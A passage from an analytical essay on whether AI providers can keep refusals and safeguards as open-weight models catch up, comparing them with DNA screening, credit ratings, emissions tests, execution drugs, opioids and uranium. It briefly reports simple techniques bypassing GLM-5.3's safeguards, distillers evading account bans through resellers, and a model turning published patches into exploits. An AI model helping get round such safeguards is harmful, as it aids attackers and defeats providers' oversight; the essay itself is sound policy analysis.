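People who make this argument assume that a refused customer will always find a substitute. Some go further and argue that refusing makes things worse, because a criminal who uses an API leaves records and can lose the account, whereas nobody has to monitor a downloaded model. According to The Next Web's *Open-weight AI caught the frontier on capability. On safety, it didn’t*, GLM-5.2 refused none of the hacking or dual-use biology tasks in a test by SaferAI, a non-profit.

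Refusal can also hold back defenders. In *GLM-5.2, not Mythos, is the real security emergency*, Saxe complained that defenders could not use Mythos at the same time that attackers gained a nearly comparable model they could run in secret. In *Open-Weight Model Advances Make the Mythos Debate Moot*, Uren (2026) also thought it was too late to keep abilities like Mythos's from people who would misuse them.

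A refusal can still prevent harm until a substitute becomes available. If criminals with access to a new model would cause $10 million of damage a month, and an equally capable open-weight model comes out five months later, refusing them prevents up to $50 million of damage, even if they all switch on the day of its release. Defenders can also use those months to repair software, which reduces the damage afterwards.

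The substitute may cost more as well. *GLM-5.3 Makes Cybersecurity Gains* reports that GLM-5.2's successor has 320 billion parameters, far too many for an ordinary laptop, so an attacker has to rent servers or pay somebody who runs the model. If this adds $5,000 in expense and trouble, it stops a fraudster who expects to make $3,000 but not a gang that expects to make $1 million. Saxe predicts that criminals will sell access to open-weight models much as they already sell malware, which would bring the cost down.

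A provider might also refuse because it does not want to take part in the harm, even if its refusal changes nothing. In *Utilitarianism: For and Against* (1973), written with J. J. C. Smart, the philosopher Bernard Williams describes George, a chemist who badly needs work and is offered a job researching chemical and biological weapons. If George turns it down, a keener chemist will take it. Williams thought it was wrong to conclude that George must accept, because people have a special responsibility for what they do themselves. But he did not think this responsibility settled every case. In his other example, soldiers will kill twenty captives unless a man shoots one of them, in which case the other nineteen will go free. Williams thought the man should probably shoot. A provider could reasonably refuse to help build a weapon on these grounds, but the argument is weaker if the refusal leaves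 victims worse off.

Finally, one company's refusal may influence others. If it leads the two rivals in the table to refuse 90% of criminals instead of 80%, the chance that both refuse rises from 64% to 81%. There are small signs of such influence among developers of open weights. Z.ai released GLM-5.3's weights only after two weeks of safety evaluation with vetted security partners. Baptista and Chen quote an observer who saw this as a sign that Chinese developers were managing the risks of open weights with more sophistication. But the delay was short and did not keep the model safe for long. *GLM-5.3 and the spread of advanced cyber capabilities* (Fasano, Fleischer and colleagues, 2026), a study by Anthropic, reports that simple techniques got around the model's safeguards in 64% to 100% of attempts.

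### How much time does a lead buy?

*How Far Behind Are Open-Weight Models?* (Raschka, 2026) measures how far open-weight models lag behind closed ones by taking an open-weight model's score on a general index of ability and finding the first day on which a publicly available closed model had scored as high. On 3 December 2026, the best open-weight model was Kimi K3.1 Pro, from the Chinese developer Moonshot. Claude Fable 5.1 had reached Kimi's score 93 days earlier. The best American open-weight model, Amazon's Ergo, was 177 days behind closed models.

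The lag is longer for hacking, at six to seven months by Epoch AI's October estimate (Barry, *Open-weight AI models are 6-7 months behind on cyber*, 2026). In the scores behind that estimate, GLM-5.3 got 160, between GPT-5.4 (157, released in March) and GPT-5.5 (162, released in April), and Mythos Preview got 165 (Mantell and Stewart, *The Epoch Brief*, 2026). Some of the scores are based on only a few tests.

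Part of the difference comes from when each lag was measured. A lag grows by a day every day until a better open-weight model comes out. Kimi K3.1 Pro was 64 days behind when Moonshot released its weights on 4 November, and 93 days behind a month later. Epoch AI made its estimate in October for GLM-5.3, whose weights had been available since August, so an attacker who downloaded them as soon as possible was more like five months behind. Epoch AI also counted Mythos Preview, which the public could not use, whereas Raschka counted only public models.

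Developers can also withhold a particular ability. *Kimi K3.1 Pro* (Maier, 2026) describes how Moonshot removed security-related data from two stages of training because it did not want open weights to advance the frontier of hacking. In Moonshot's own test, a version trained with the data solved 90.5% of tasks that required a working exploit, and the released version solved 81.0%. Removing the data therefore widens the gap in hacking slightly.

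Open models can be closer to closed models at hacking than they are overall. CAISI, the US government's centre for testing AI, found that GLM-5.2 was comparable overall to a closed model from December 2025, but its hacking ability matched that of one from February 2026. The measured gap also depends on the test. *How far behind are open models?* found that open models trailed by four to six months on public benchmarks and by eight to ten on private ones, which developers cannot train for as easily.

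Frontier models' lead over open-weight models in hacking has shrunk since 2025. The UK AI Security Institute's (AISI) *How Far Behind the Frontier are Leading Open Weight Models on Cyber?* put it at four to seven months in July 2026, down from six to ten through most of the previous year. In December, AISI's *Kimi K3.1 Pro performs comparably to Claude Mythos 5* reported that the gap had broadly held. Mythos 5 came out in June and Kimi's weights in November, so the lag on AISI's tests was about five months.

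Closed models keep improving in the meantime, and by October the best scored 171 on Epoch AI's hacking index. A provider that filters its newest model can therefore still withhold abilities that criminals cannot get from downloadable models, but each ability stays scarce for only a few months.

### How copying shortens the lead

A developer can catch up faster by distilling a stronger model. It can train its own model on the stronger model's answers, and it can also have the stronger model grade its model's attempts, so it doesn't have to build a good grader.

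Anthropic's *Detecting and preventing distillation attacks* (2026) accused three Chinese developers of doing this through about 24,000 fraudulent accounts.

| Developer | Exchanges with Claude | Main targets |
|---|---|---|
| MiniMax | Over 13 million | Coding and the use of software tools |
| Moonshot | Over 3.4 million | Reasoning, tools, coding and computer vision |
| DeepSeek | Over 150,000 | Reasoning and grading |

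Anthropic did not sell Claude in China, so it had already refused these customers. They used Claude anyway through resellers that hid who they were, so they did not need another supplier. The resellers spread requests over many accounts and replaced each one that Anthropic closed. One network ran more than 20,000 accounts at once and mixed requests meant to copy Claude with ordinary customers' requests. When Anthropic released a new model during MiniMax's copying campaign, MiniMax moved nearly half its traffic to that model within 24 hours. Anthropic responded with stricter identity checks, filters that look for copying, and information-sharing with other laboratories and cloud companies. According to Just Security, OpenAI made a similar complaint about DeepSeek to a House committee.

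Nobody has shown how many months the copying saved. Anthropic said that Chinese developers' rapid progress depended "in significant part" on American models, but it had a commercial interest in saying so. In *国模沉寂两个月，Kimi K3.1 Pro挽尊了吗？*, a column on the Chinese news site ifeng, She Zongming (2026) pointed out that Kimi K3.1 Pro improved after Anthropic had strengthened its defences, and that Moonshot attributes the strength of the earlier K3 to its own technical innovations. This is good evidence that Chinese models don't depend entirely on copying, but data copied earlier could still have helped, because K3.1 Pro builds on K3.

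### What did defenders do with the head start?

Project Glasswing's partners had from April until about August, when Z.ai released GLM-5.3's weights, to repair software before attackers had a similar model.

Anthropic reported that its roughly 50 partners had found more than 10,000 flaws of high or critical severity by 22 May. Mozilla had already fixed the 271 flaws it found in Firefox. Anthropic also scanned more than 1,000 open-source projects itself and published running totals. The May figure for patches comes from *Anthropic's coordinated vulnerability disclosure dashboard* (Coopersmith, 2026). The later figures come from two analyses by the security company VulnCheck, *The Anthropic Glasswing Receipts Are Starting to Trickle In* (Garrity, 2026) and *After 7-months, Glasswing Overwelms Maintainers with Underwhelming Findings* (VulnCheck, 2026).

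| Open-source software, 2026 | Flaws reported as found | Patches on Anthropic's dashboard | Fixes in Anthropic's ledger |
|---|---|---|---|
| Late May | 23,019 | 97 | — |
| Around the start of September | 26,153 | 421 | 202 |
| Early November | 37,966 | — | 217 |

Even by the higher count, maintainers had patched under 2% of the reported flaws when GLM-5.3 came out. Garrity could not reconcile the dashboard with the ledger. The security expert Bruce Schneier criticised Anthropic in *Anthropic's Project Glasswing Update* for releasing too little detail for outsiders to check.

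The totals also overstate how much needed fixing. By May, experts had checked 1,752 of the flaws that Mythos rated high or critical. About 91% were real, but only 62% were actually high or critical. By November, the list included 1,654 duplicates, and Anthropic had withdrawn another 419 entries.

However, the public totals leave out much of the repair work. KIberblick's *Glasswing* (2026) points out that they exclude flaws that partners such as Microsoft and Cisco find and quietly patch in their own products. Those products may have benefited most, because their owners employ staff to repair them.

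Open-source projects often rely on volunteers, and a serious flaw took an average of two weeks to patch. Some maintainers asked Anthropic to slow down. Giving more people Mythos would have produced more reports, but maintainers already lacked time to deal with them, which weakens Saxe's complaint as far as open-source software is concerned. By contrast, business customers used Claude Opus 4.7, a model anyone could buy, to patch over 2,100 flaws in three weeks, mostly in their own code.

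Publishing a fix can also help attackers until users install it. In *AI can turn public security fixes into working exploits*, Ament, Edelman and Barry (2026) tested GLM-5.3 on security fixes that Mozilla had published but not yet delivered to Firefox users. The model turned them into working attacks on six releases for about $1,000 each. A head start therefore protects people only if the fixes reach their computers before it ends.

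Some people called the wave of critical flaws disclosed in October "Black October". Lambert (2026), in *Was I wrong about open models & cyber risks?*, described it as the moment when the cyber risks of AI began to materialise. But successful defenders would also produce a wave of disclosures, so it does not show that attackers were winning.

### Anthropic and the Pentagon

The customer in the most prominent refusal of 2026 was the US government. The Pentagon had awarded Anthropic, Google, OpenAI and xAI contracts worth up to $200 million each in July 2025. Early in 2026 it insisted that suppliers allow every lawful use of their models. Anthropic wanted to keep two exceptions, for mass surveillance of Americans and for fully autonomous weapons, which attack targets without a human deciding to.

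On 26 February Amodei publicly refused to give these up. The next day President Trump ordered federal agencies to stop using Anthropic's products and gave the Pentagon six months to phase them out. Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth said he would designate the company a supply-chain risk, a designation that would also restrict military contractors' use of Claude.

The Pentagon had other suppliers ready. xAI had already accepted "all lawful use" on classified systems, according to Axios, and OpenAI announced its own agreement within hours of the Pentagon's deadline. *Our agreement with the Department of War* (2026) lists three uses OpenAI would not allow: mass domestic surveillance, directing autonomous weapons, and high-stakes automated decisions such as social credit scores.

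The restrictions in the contract language OpenAI published were narrower than that list. The contract permitted all lawful purposes but barred the model from independently directing autonomous weapons where law, regulation or Pentagon policy required human control. OpenAI said the contract referred to these rules as they stood at signing, so a later change in the law would not loosen the restrictions. OpenAI also kept the models on cloud servers, where it could run its own filters, and arranged to involve staff with security clearance. After criticism, it added wording against intentional surveillance of Americans.

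Anthropic and OpenAI differed mainly over who would set the limits. Anthropic wanted to prohibit certain uses even if they were legal, while OpenAI relied largely on existing law and technical controls.

By the displacement formula, Anthropic's refusal probably prevented little, because the Pentagon immediately found other willing suppliers. But the six-month phase-out suggests that replacing Claude took longer than signing a new contract. The refusal may also have improved OpenAI's bargaining position. Altman said OpenAI shared Anthropic's main limits, and the Pentagon might have been less willing to write any of those limits into a contract if it had not just lost a supplier over them. Nobody outside the negotiations can tell whether OpenAI would have got the same terms anyway.

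Anthropic challenged the designation in court. In August a federal court in California found that one version was unconstitutional retaliation for the company's speech. On 25 September a federal appeals court voted two to one to uphold another version, which rested on a different law. The law firm Herbert Smith Freehills Kramer explains in *Supply Chain Risk Designation Upheld* (2026) that the majority accepted the government's argument that Anthropic's ability to influence its models was a security risk. In October Anthropic asked the full court to rehear the case, and the ruling still stood in mid-November. A provider needs control over its model to enforce any safety rule, and the government successfully used that control as a reason to exclude Anthropic.

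### Police use of facial recognition

Within four days in June 2020, during the protests over the police killing of George Floyd, three large technology companies limited their sales of facial recognition. Critics had warned for years that the technology made more mistakes with darker-skinned faces and could lead to wrongful arrests.

| Company | What it announced | Exception or condition |
|---|---|---|
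| IBM | It would no longer offer general-purpose facial recognition | It opposed uses such as mass surveillance and racial profiling |
| Amazon | A one-year ban on police use of its Rekognition software | Groups fighting human trafficking could continue |
| Microsoft | No sales to US police departments | Until the country had a law grounded in human rights |

Police forces had other suppliers. NEC and Idemia, two established sellers of biometric systems, stayed in the market, as did Clearview AI, a start-up that had built its database by collecting photographs from the internet without people's permission. In 2023 Clearview's chief executive told the BBC that American police had run nearly a million searches with its software.

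The three companies also gave up less than their size suggests. None was a leading supplier to the police, and Microsoft said it was not selling facial recognition to US police departments at the time. Their withdrawal therefore removed few of the products police forces were using, and it left more of the market to a company with fewer scruples about collecting data.

Amazon hoped its one-year ban would give Congress time to pass suitable rules. Congress passed none in that time, and Amazon extended the ban indefinitely. Boston, however, banned its police from using facial recognition two weeks after Amazon announced its original ban, and Portland, Oregon, adopted a ban in September 2020. But San Francisco had already banned police use in 2019, and the 2020 protests put pressure on city councils as well as companies, so it is hard to say how much the companies' example contributed.

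IBM itself did not refuse all facial recognition work. In 2023 The Verge and the British group Liberty Investigates reported that it had signed a £54.7 million contract to develop a biometrics platform for the UK government, including a facial-matching system for police and immigration officials. IBM said the contract was consistent with its 2020 commitment because the system was not general-purpose and did not support mass surveillance.

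## What happened to voluntary gatekeeping in other industries?

Sellers of DNA, medicines, credit ratings and nuclear fuel have also had to decide which customers to check or refuse. Their markets range from a government monopoly to thousands of competing garages, so they allow some comparison of shortage, market power and competition. DNA companies and drug makers chose to restrict their sales, and credit rating agencies set their own standards. The law required emissions-testing garages, opioid wholesalers and the American uranium programme to make checks, so those three cases can show only how market conditions affect mandatory checks.

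### DNA companies kept screening but seldom refused

DNA synthesis companies make DNA from sequences that customers submit, usually for ordinary research. A skilled scientist can rebuild some viruses from synthetic DNA, so in 2009 a group of companies founded the International Gene Synthesis Consortium (IGSC) and agreed to screen orders. *Options for Synthetic DNA Order Screening, Revisited* (DiEuliis, Carter and Gronvall, 2017) explains that members voluntarily check their customers and compare longer sequences with those of regulated pathogens. Members handle an estimated 80% of the world's DNA synthesis, but many other companies also sell it, and customers rarely queue.

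The price of a synthetic gene has fallen from several dollars per base (one letter of the sequence) around 2000 to less than ten cents. IFP's *Preventing the Misuse of DNA Synthesis* points out that screening makes up a growing share of the cost as synthesis gets cheaper. If an employee spends $25 worth of time following up a suspicious order for a gene of 1,000 bases, the follow-up costs 0.6% of the order's price at $4 a base and 31% at 8 cents a base. OpenAI had the same problem with the cost of human review as the price of generating text fell.

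Edison, Toner and Esvelt (2026), in *Assembling unregulated DNA segments bypasses synthesis screening*, tested how well the voluntary system worked. With law enforcement's knowledge, they ordered disguised fragments of the 1918 influenza virus, which killed about 50 million people, from 38 companies. They used a pseudonym and the office address of an organisation without a laboratory. Thirty-six companies shipped the fragments. Genetic Literacy Project's *The Spanish flu killed 50 million people* (2024) gives the number of IGSC members among them, from which the number of non-members can be calculated.

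| Companies tested | Shipped influenza fragments |
|---|---|
| IGSC members | 12 of 13 |
| Other companies | 24 of 25 |
| Eight of the other companies, in a second test without any disguise | 8 of 8 |

In the first test, only one of the 36 companies asked for proof that someone had authorised the work. It had recognised the genetic code for ricin, a poison, which was also in the order, but it shipped the influenza fragments without comment. The second test took place several weeks after the date by which law enforcement officials had indicated they would have spoken to the companies.

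These results do not show that members screened as badly as everyone else, because the fragments were legal to sell and harmless individually, and the test could not distinguish companies that missed them from companies that noticed and shipped anyway. Several members later told Edison and colleagues that they had noticed, but could not delay a legal order to ask for authorisation without losing the customer to a less careful company. Edison and colleagues may have reason to favour this explanation, since they want stricter rules and Esvelt helped to found an organisation that provides free screening software, but it is plausible.

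DNA synthesis is one of the few industries with many rivals and no general shortage, the conditions under which the strong claim predicts that voluntary gatekeeping will end. Yet IGSC members have screened orders at their own expense for nearly two decades. This is only weak evidence against the strong claim, because the members in the test checked for dangerous sequences but rarely refused anyone. Competition seems to have eliminated refusals, which would have sent customers to other suppliers, but not screening, which customers don't notice. Even if all 13 members had refused, the buyer would still have had 24 willing suppliers.

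Legal pressure had more effect, at least in France. In 2024 the French authorities drew attention to a rule that covers some fragments of dangerous pathogens and carries criminal penalties. Edison and colleagues report that companies serving French researchers then began to adopt screening tools, including some that had earlier turned down free ones. They give no figures, so the size of the change is unclear.

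US policy on screening synthetic DNA orders has changed several times. According to *The Evolution of the United States Nucleic Acid Screening Policies* (2026), the government published voluntary guidance in 2010, made screening a condition of research funding in 2023 and revoked that condition in 2025. NTI's *New U.S. DNA screening policy covers federal grantees. What about everyone else?* describes a new policy that the White House issued on 5 November 2026. Once it takes full effect in October 2027, anyone with federal life-sciences funding will have to buy synthetic DNA from certified suppliers. To be certified, a supplier must screen orders with software that the National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST) has verified, check its customers and report suspicious orders. Buyers who break the rules can lose federal funding for up to five years.

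The policy lets privately funded buyers use any supplier, and NTI notes that a supplier with only private customers has little reason to pay for screening. Wang Fang (2026), in *美国出台监管合成DNA的新规定*, a Chinese summary of a report in Science, adds that the policy does not cover the many DNA-printing machines already in laboratories and gives NIST a lot of work without enough money to do it.

Major American synthesis companies have endorsed a law that would cover the whole market. Bills are pending in both chambers of Congress. Bergeson & Campbell's *Senate Bill Would Establish Federal Biotechnology Security Framework* summarises one under which the Commerce Department would require all gene synthesis providers to screen orders and customers. Companies that lose business to less careful competitors would naturally support such a law. But they may also hope to shape it to suit themselves, a risk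 that Hopkins (2026) raises in *Nucleic acid synthesis screening at an inflection point*.

### Do credit ratings get worse when agencies compete?

A credit rating is an agency's judgement of how likely a borrower is to repay. The borrower usually pays for it and wants a high one, while investors use it without paying. Until the early 1970s, agencies charged investors instead. They switched around the time cheap photocopying made it easy for investors to get copies of ratings they had not bought.

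Moody's and Standard & Poor's dominated the American credit rating market until Fitch, a much smaller agency, began to expand through mergers in 1997. In the median industry, Fitch's share of corporate bond ratings rose from less than a tenth in 1997 to about a third in 2007. Fitch grew faster in some industries than in others, and Becker and Milbourn (2011), in *How did increased competition affect credit ratings?*, used these differences to study how Moody's and Standard & Poor's responded between 1995 and 2006.

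They found that ratings by Moody's and Standard & Poor's rose where Fitch gained market share. When Fitch's share was 14 percentage points higher, about one firm in five had a rating one step better, such as A instead of A−. After they also adjusted for each firm's finances and its usual rating, the figure was one in nine. Ratings rose more for firms with a lot of debt, which benefit most from a good rating.

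The higher ratings were also worse at separating safe borrowers from risky ones. Without that change, they would have done little damage. Firms with a "speculative" rating were 7.7 times as likely to default within three years as firms with an "investment grade" rating where Fitch's share was low, but only 2.2 times as likely where it was high. Ratings also became a poorer guide to the interest rates investors demanded.

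Becker and Milbourn found that company accounts predicted defaults no less well in the industries where Fitch had grown, which suggests that Fitch had not simply grown where defaults were hard to predict. Borrowers also could not escape a strict agency by refusing to hire it, because Moody's and Standard & Poor's rated almost every public corporate bond, whether or not the borrower paid. Becker and Milbourn concluded that competition had probably reduced the future profits that made a reputation for accuracy worth protecting. Klein and Leffler made this argument in 1981, and Keeley applied it to banks.

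Other economists dispute the finding. Bae, Kang and Wang (2015), in *Does Increased Competition Affect Credit Ratings?*, re-examined Fitch's growth in the same market and found no relation between Fitch's share and the level of ratings after controlling for unobserved differences between industries. For government debt, *Does competition improve sovereign credit rating quality* found that Moody's and Standard & Poor's gave higher ratings after Fitch gained share but lower ratings after DBRS, a fourth agency, gained share. The effect of competition may therefore depend on who the competitor is.

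Who pays may also matter. Becker and Milbourn cite research that found competition had good effects among stock analysts. Those analysts are paid indirectly by investors, who want accuracy, and their mistakes come to light sooner than a bad rating on a 20-year bond. An AI provider is more like a rating agency, because the customer whose request it checks also pays it.

### Garages pass more cars when drivers can go elsewhere

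New York State requires drivers to have their cars' emissions tested and licenses private garages to do it. The state also fixes the price, which was about $27 around New York City and $11 elsewhere during the years studied in *Customer-Driven Misconduct* (Bennett, Pierce and colleagues, 2013). A garage therefore cannot compete for drivers by charging less, but it can gain a reputation for passing cars that should fail. The test fee is small compared with what a loyal customer spends on repairs, and drivers whose cars failed were 11% less likely to return the next year.

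Bennett and colleagues analysed 28 million vehicle tests from 2007 to 2010 at more than 11,000 garages. They counted each garage's rivals within 0.2 miles and adjusted for the neighbourhood and each car's model, age and mileage. The average pass rate was 93%. Each additional rival raised it by a little under 0.1 percentage points, so roughly one in every hundred cars that would have failed passed instead.

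Several comparisons suggest that the extra passes came from cheating:

- Garages that tested only their own organisation's vehicles, such as police cars, did not become more lenient when they had neighbours.
- Competition affected cars from before model year 2001 but had almost no effect on newer ones, whose results were harder to manipulate.
- It made no clear difference for luxury cars, whose owners were less inclined to switch garages.
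- New garages responded about four times as strongly as established ones.

The New York effect is reliable but tiny. *Competition and Misconduct in Certification Markets* (Barahona, Montero and Skorin, 2026) found a far larger effect in Chile, where the government decides how many firms may test cars in each local market. About half of the markets had only one firm, and between 2013 and 2024 the government added competitors in 13 markets. The study used more than 15 million tests of older cars to follow the same vehicles and firms before and after a competitor entered.

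| | New York | Chile |
|---|---|---|
| Comparison | Garages with more or fewer rivals nearby | The same firm before and after a rival entered |
| Usual pass rate for emissions | 93% | 90% before entry |
| Effect of one more rival | Less than 0.1 points | About 5 points |
| Share of failures that became passes | About 1% | About half |

Air pollution rose by about 20% in the Chilean markets that gained a competitor. The effect on pass rates was largest when a monopoly ended, and later competitors had little additional effect. Barahona and colleagues think this explains the New York result, since most garages there already had competitors within driving distance, even if none was within two blocks. When they applied the New York method to Santiago, which has many testing firms, they also found almost no effect.

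If AI safeguards follow the same pattern, a second comparable provider will affect them far more than a sixth will. A researcher who studied only today's crowded market for cheap models might then wrongly conclude that competition is harmless.

Barahona and colleagues also found that pass rates began to rise at least two quarters before the new competitor opened, apparently because existing firms wanted a reputation for easy tests by the time drivers had a choice. Anthropic could likewise have reduced Fable's interruptions in anticipation of Astra.

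In Barahona and colleagues' theory, two firms in a market would both gain by staying honest, because they share the same drivers either way and cheating puts their licences at risk. But each fears that the other will cheat first. The Chilean firms failed to cooperate, even though there were often only two of them and inspections were intensive. Barahona and colleagues therefore recommend that companies bid to be the only tester in an area, so that they compete before winning the market rather than afterwards. In Chile's tenders, larger contracts attracted more bidders and lower prices.

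The comparison with AI is limited because garages' prices were fixed. Garages could not lower their prices to make up for a strict test, and Dewatripont and Tirole's argument only applies when firms can do this. Anthropic and OpenAI can lower their prices to make up for an annoying filter.

### Drug makers could afford to refuse prisons

In 2011 the Danish company Lundbeck was the only US supplier of Nembutal, an injectable sedative. Several states had begun using it in executions because Hospira, the only American maker of their previous execution drug, had stopped producing that drug. Lundbeck objected to this use and considered withdrawing Nembutal altogether, but doctors still needed it for patients with severe epilepsy.

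In July 2011 Lundbeck began to review every order and to refuse prisons in states that carried out lethal injections. Other buyers had to promise in writing not to resell the drug without permission. In May 2016 Pfizer, which had bought Hospira, placed similar restrictions on seven drugs. According to Reprieve, which campaigns against the death penalty, by then no company with federal approval to make a drug used in executions was still willing to sell it for that purpose.

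The companies gave up almost no revenue by refusing to supply drugs for executions. American states executed 43 people in 2011 and 20 in 2016, so even a monopoly on the drugs would have earned a large company a negligible amount, while the publicity could have damaged its whole business. Lundbeck had market power over Nembutal, but a company with a dozen rivals could also have refused without losing much revenue. The case supports the view that a voluntary restriction can last at any level of competition when the refused market is tiny and customers, staff or investors dislike it.

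States looked for substitutes. Texas, Missouri, Georgia and others obtained a version of the same drug from compounding pharmacies, which mix medicines in small batches. Many states also passed laws to keep their suppliers' names secret. Florida, Ohio and Oklahoma tried a different sedative. In 2024 Alabama carried out the first execution with nitrogen gas, a method that does not depend on drug companies.

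Restricted drugs also reached prisons through intermediaries. In April 2017 the wholesaler McKesson told an Arkansas court that the state's prison department had bought a Pfizer drug from it without disclosing the purpose. McKesson asked for the drug back, but the state kept it and executed four men that month. OpenAI's 2026 rule requiring resellers to get approval addresses the same weakness.

Some states took much longer than others to replace their execution drugs. South Carolina executed nobody between 2011 and September 2024, and resumed only after a new secrecy law helped it find a supplier. Ohio has not executed anyone since 2018, and its governor feared that companies might stop selling the state medicines it needed for other purposes. A company that supplies many products can therefore put more pressure on a buyer than its share of one small market suggests.

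The number of executions fell by more than half between 2011 and 2016, but the drug makers were responsible for only part of the fall, because juries were also imposing fewer death sentences and courts were delaying cases. In 2025 the number rose above 40 again. As with police facial recognition, determined governments found other suppliers, though for execution drugs some needed more than a decade.

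### Opioid wholesalers shipped suspicious orders despite their size

Three wholesalers, McKesson, Cardinal Health and AmerisourceBergen, handle about 90% of drug distribution in the United States. Their share of opioid painkillers was smaller because pharmacy chains such as Walgreens supplied their own shops. The three shipped about 44% of the 76 billion oxycodone and hydrocodone pills distributed between 2006 and 2012, according to the Washington Post's analysis of government data.

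Regulations under the Controlled Substances Act of 1970 require drug wholesalers to look for orders of unusual size, pattern or frequency and report them to the Drug Enforcement Administration (DEA). In letters in 2006 and 2007, the DEA reminded wholesalers of this duty and told them to investigate suspicious orders before deciding whether to ship them.

According to the Justice Department, a McKesson warehouse in Colorado processed more than 1.6 million orders for controlled drugs between June 2008 and May 2013. McKesson reported 16 of them as suspicious, or about one in 100,000, and all 16 related to a single customer it had recently dropped. Congressional investigators found that wholesalers had sent almost 9 million opioid pills in two years to one pharmacy in Kermit, West Virginia, a town of about 400 people.

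In 2008 McKesson paid $13.25 million to settle claims that it failed to report suspicious orders. In 2017 it paid $150 million and acknowledged that it had missed some orders it should have reported. The second payment was less than a tenth of its annual profit.

A large market share was therefore not enough to make these companies careful, even though the law required it. But large companies do not always have the market power to charge well above cost. Drug wholesalers keep only a few cents of each dollar of revenue, so they depend on volume, and orders are often suspicious because they are large. A wholesaler that refused a suspicious order gave up a good customer, who could then go to a competitor. The case is good evidence against the idea that concentrated industries police themselves, but weaker evidence about companies with high margins.

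The wholesalers could also shift responsibility to others. They argued that they supplied licensed pharmacies, which filled doctors' prescriptions, and that the DEA itself limited how many opioids manufacturers could produce. When several parties are supposed to check, each can assume that the others have done it. An AI developer, the cloud company that hosts its model and the business that builds a product on it could make the same assumption.

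The large penalties came years after most of the shipments. In 2022 the three companies finalised a settlement worth up to $21 billion over 18 years, without admitting wrongdoing. They also agreed to fund an independent clearinghouse that combines their shipment data. Without the combined data, a wholesaler may see an ordinary order from a pharmacy that is buying the same amount from two other wholesalers, just as a DNA company cannot see what its customer has bought elsewhere.

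### A uranium shortage sent buyers to new suppliers

Most nuclear power stations need enriched uranium, which contains more of the type of uranium atom that splits easily. If enriched further, it can fuel a bomb. In the early 1970s the Atomic Energy Commission (AEC), an American government agency, supplied nearly all the enriched uranium sold outside the communist countries. Foreign buyers had to accept inspections and promise not to make weapons. Most also needed American permission to reprocess their used fuel, which would give them plutonium.

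By mid-1974 the US Atomic Energy Commission had promised all the capacity of its three uranium enrichment plants to existing customers, and it stopped accepting new orders. It also told some foreign customers, including Brazil, that contracts they had already signed were now conditional. The law tied its prices to its costs, so it could not raise them to reduce demand. The Nixon administration wanted private companies to build the next plant.

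The AEC had a near-monopoly, a long queue and a price below what buyers would have paid, so turning away a customer it distrusted would have cost it nothing. But it also turned away trustworthy customers. An electricity company planning a reactor that would run for decades could not wait for the AEC to find more capacity.

Some buyers turned to Eurodif, a French-led consortium, or to Urenco, which Britain, West Germany and the Netherlands had set up. The Soviet Union was also selling enrichment to Western Europe. In June 1975, despite American objections, West Germany agreed to sell Brazil reactors and technology for enriching uranium and reprocessing fuel. Brazil, which the United States could have supplied with fuel under inspection, was now trying to acquire the means to make its own. When Congress tightened the conditions on nuclear exports in 1978, many foreign buyers could turn to other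 suppliers.

The shortage was only one reason these competitors emerged. European governments already wanted to depend less on the United States, which is why Urenco's founders signed their treaty in 1970 and Eurodif was set up in 1973. The oil crisis of 1973 strengthened that wish. The closed order book probably sped up the loss of American control, but buyers who left still faced some controls, because the new suppliers imposed their own safeguards and the main exporting countries began to agree on common rules from 1975.

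Scarcity therefore had opposite effects at first and later on. In 1974 it meant that the United States lost nothing by refusing a customer. Over the following decade it gave rivals the customers they needed to pay for their plants, which made later American refusals less effective. An AI provider that leaves ordinary customers waiting could help its competitors in the same way, including any that vet less carefully. The European businesses and governments Leicht discusses, which cannot count on access to American models, would be obvious customers for those competitors.

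### Which resemblances to AI hold?

| Case | Scarcity and market power | What happened | Size of the risky market | Who bears the harm |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| DNA synthesis | No general shortage, many sellers | Members still screen, but 36 of 38 companies shipped | Small | The public |
| Execution drugs | One supplier of Nembutal, later many companies with similar policies | Refusals lasted, and many states found substitutes | Tiny | Condemned prisoners |
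| Credit ratings | Two dominant agencies, then a third | Ratings rose in one study, with no effect in another | Large, since every borrower wants a high rating | Mainly investors |
| Emissions tests | From local monopolies to crowded markets | Garages became more lenient, above all when a monopoly ended | Large, since 7–10% of cars failed | People who breathe the air |
| Opioids | Three very large wholesalers with thin margins | They shipped suspicious orders despite a legal duty | Large | Patients, families and towns |
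| Enriched uranium | Severe shortage at a near-monopoly | Buyers turned to new suppliers | Few buyers, very large contracts | Countries within reach of a new nuclear power |

The size of the risky market seems to matter at least as much as the number of sellers. Drug makers kept refusing to sell execution drugs to prisons for years because they lost so little business by it, while opioid wholesalers and garages would have lost a lot by being strict. Most of what AI providers block is closer to the prison case, since people who want help with ransomware spend little compared with ordinary programmers. But that comparison is too optimistic in one respect. Lundbeck could identify a prison by its address, whereas a hacking filter also blocks legitimate security companies, whose business is worth far more than the criminals'. When the unwanted customer is large, as the Pentagon and Chinese-owned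 companies were for Anthropic, the opioid case is a closer match.

The comparisons fail most clearly because AI models can be copied. A new supplier of enriched uranium needed a plant that took years to build, and a compounding pharmacy has to make every batch of a drug, but one careless release of a model's weights can supply every customer who was refused. A refusal in AI is therefore likely to work for months, whereas the drug makers' restrictions held for years in some states. Credit ratings are the closest comparison, since investors could photocopy them. That copying changed who paid the rating agencies, and so whom the agencies had a reason to please.

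An AI provider has better control over its product than most of these sellers had, because if it sells access through an API, it can monitor how customers use it after the sale. Lundbeck could not follow a vial after a wholesaler had resold it, and a DNA company does not see what happens in the laboratory.

In all six cases, much of the harm falls on people other than the customer, as it does when a criminal misuses an AI model. The outcome can still depend on how much of the harm the customer shares. Chilean garages became more lenient about safety defects as well as emissions, yet Barahona and colleagues found no increase in accidents. They suggest that drivers noticed their bad brakes and had them repaired, or drove more carefully, even though the car had passed. Drivers did not have the same reason to repair a dirty exhaust. Victims of an AI-assisted attack, like the people who breathe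 the exhaust, are not the provider's customers and so cannot respond by taking their business elsewhere.

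## What could keep safeguards in place once capability is abundant?

When computing is plentiful and several rivals sell equally good models, a provider loses the waiting customers and high profits that made its safeguards easier to keep. Anyone it turns away can also get the same help elsewhere. Laws, liability, industry agreements and better filters could each make up for part of this.

### The same rules for every provider

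A legal duty on every provider removes the penalty for being stricter than rivals. In the earlier example, a provider that installed an annoying filter alone had to cut its price from $2.30 to $2.00 per GPU-hour and lost 10 cents on every hour. If the law makes all providers install the filter, customers can't escape it by switching. Each provider's running costs still rise from $2.00 to $2.10 per GPU-hour, but if providers pass the increase on, the price rises to $2.40 and the margin stays at 30 cents.

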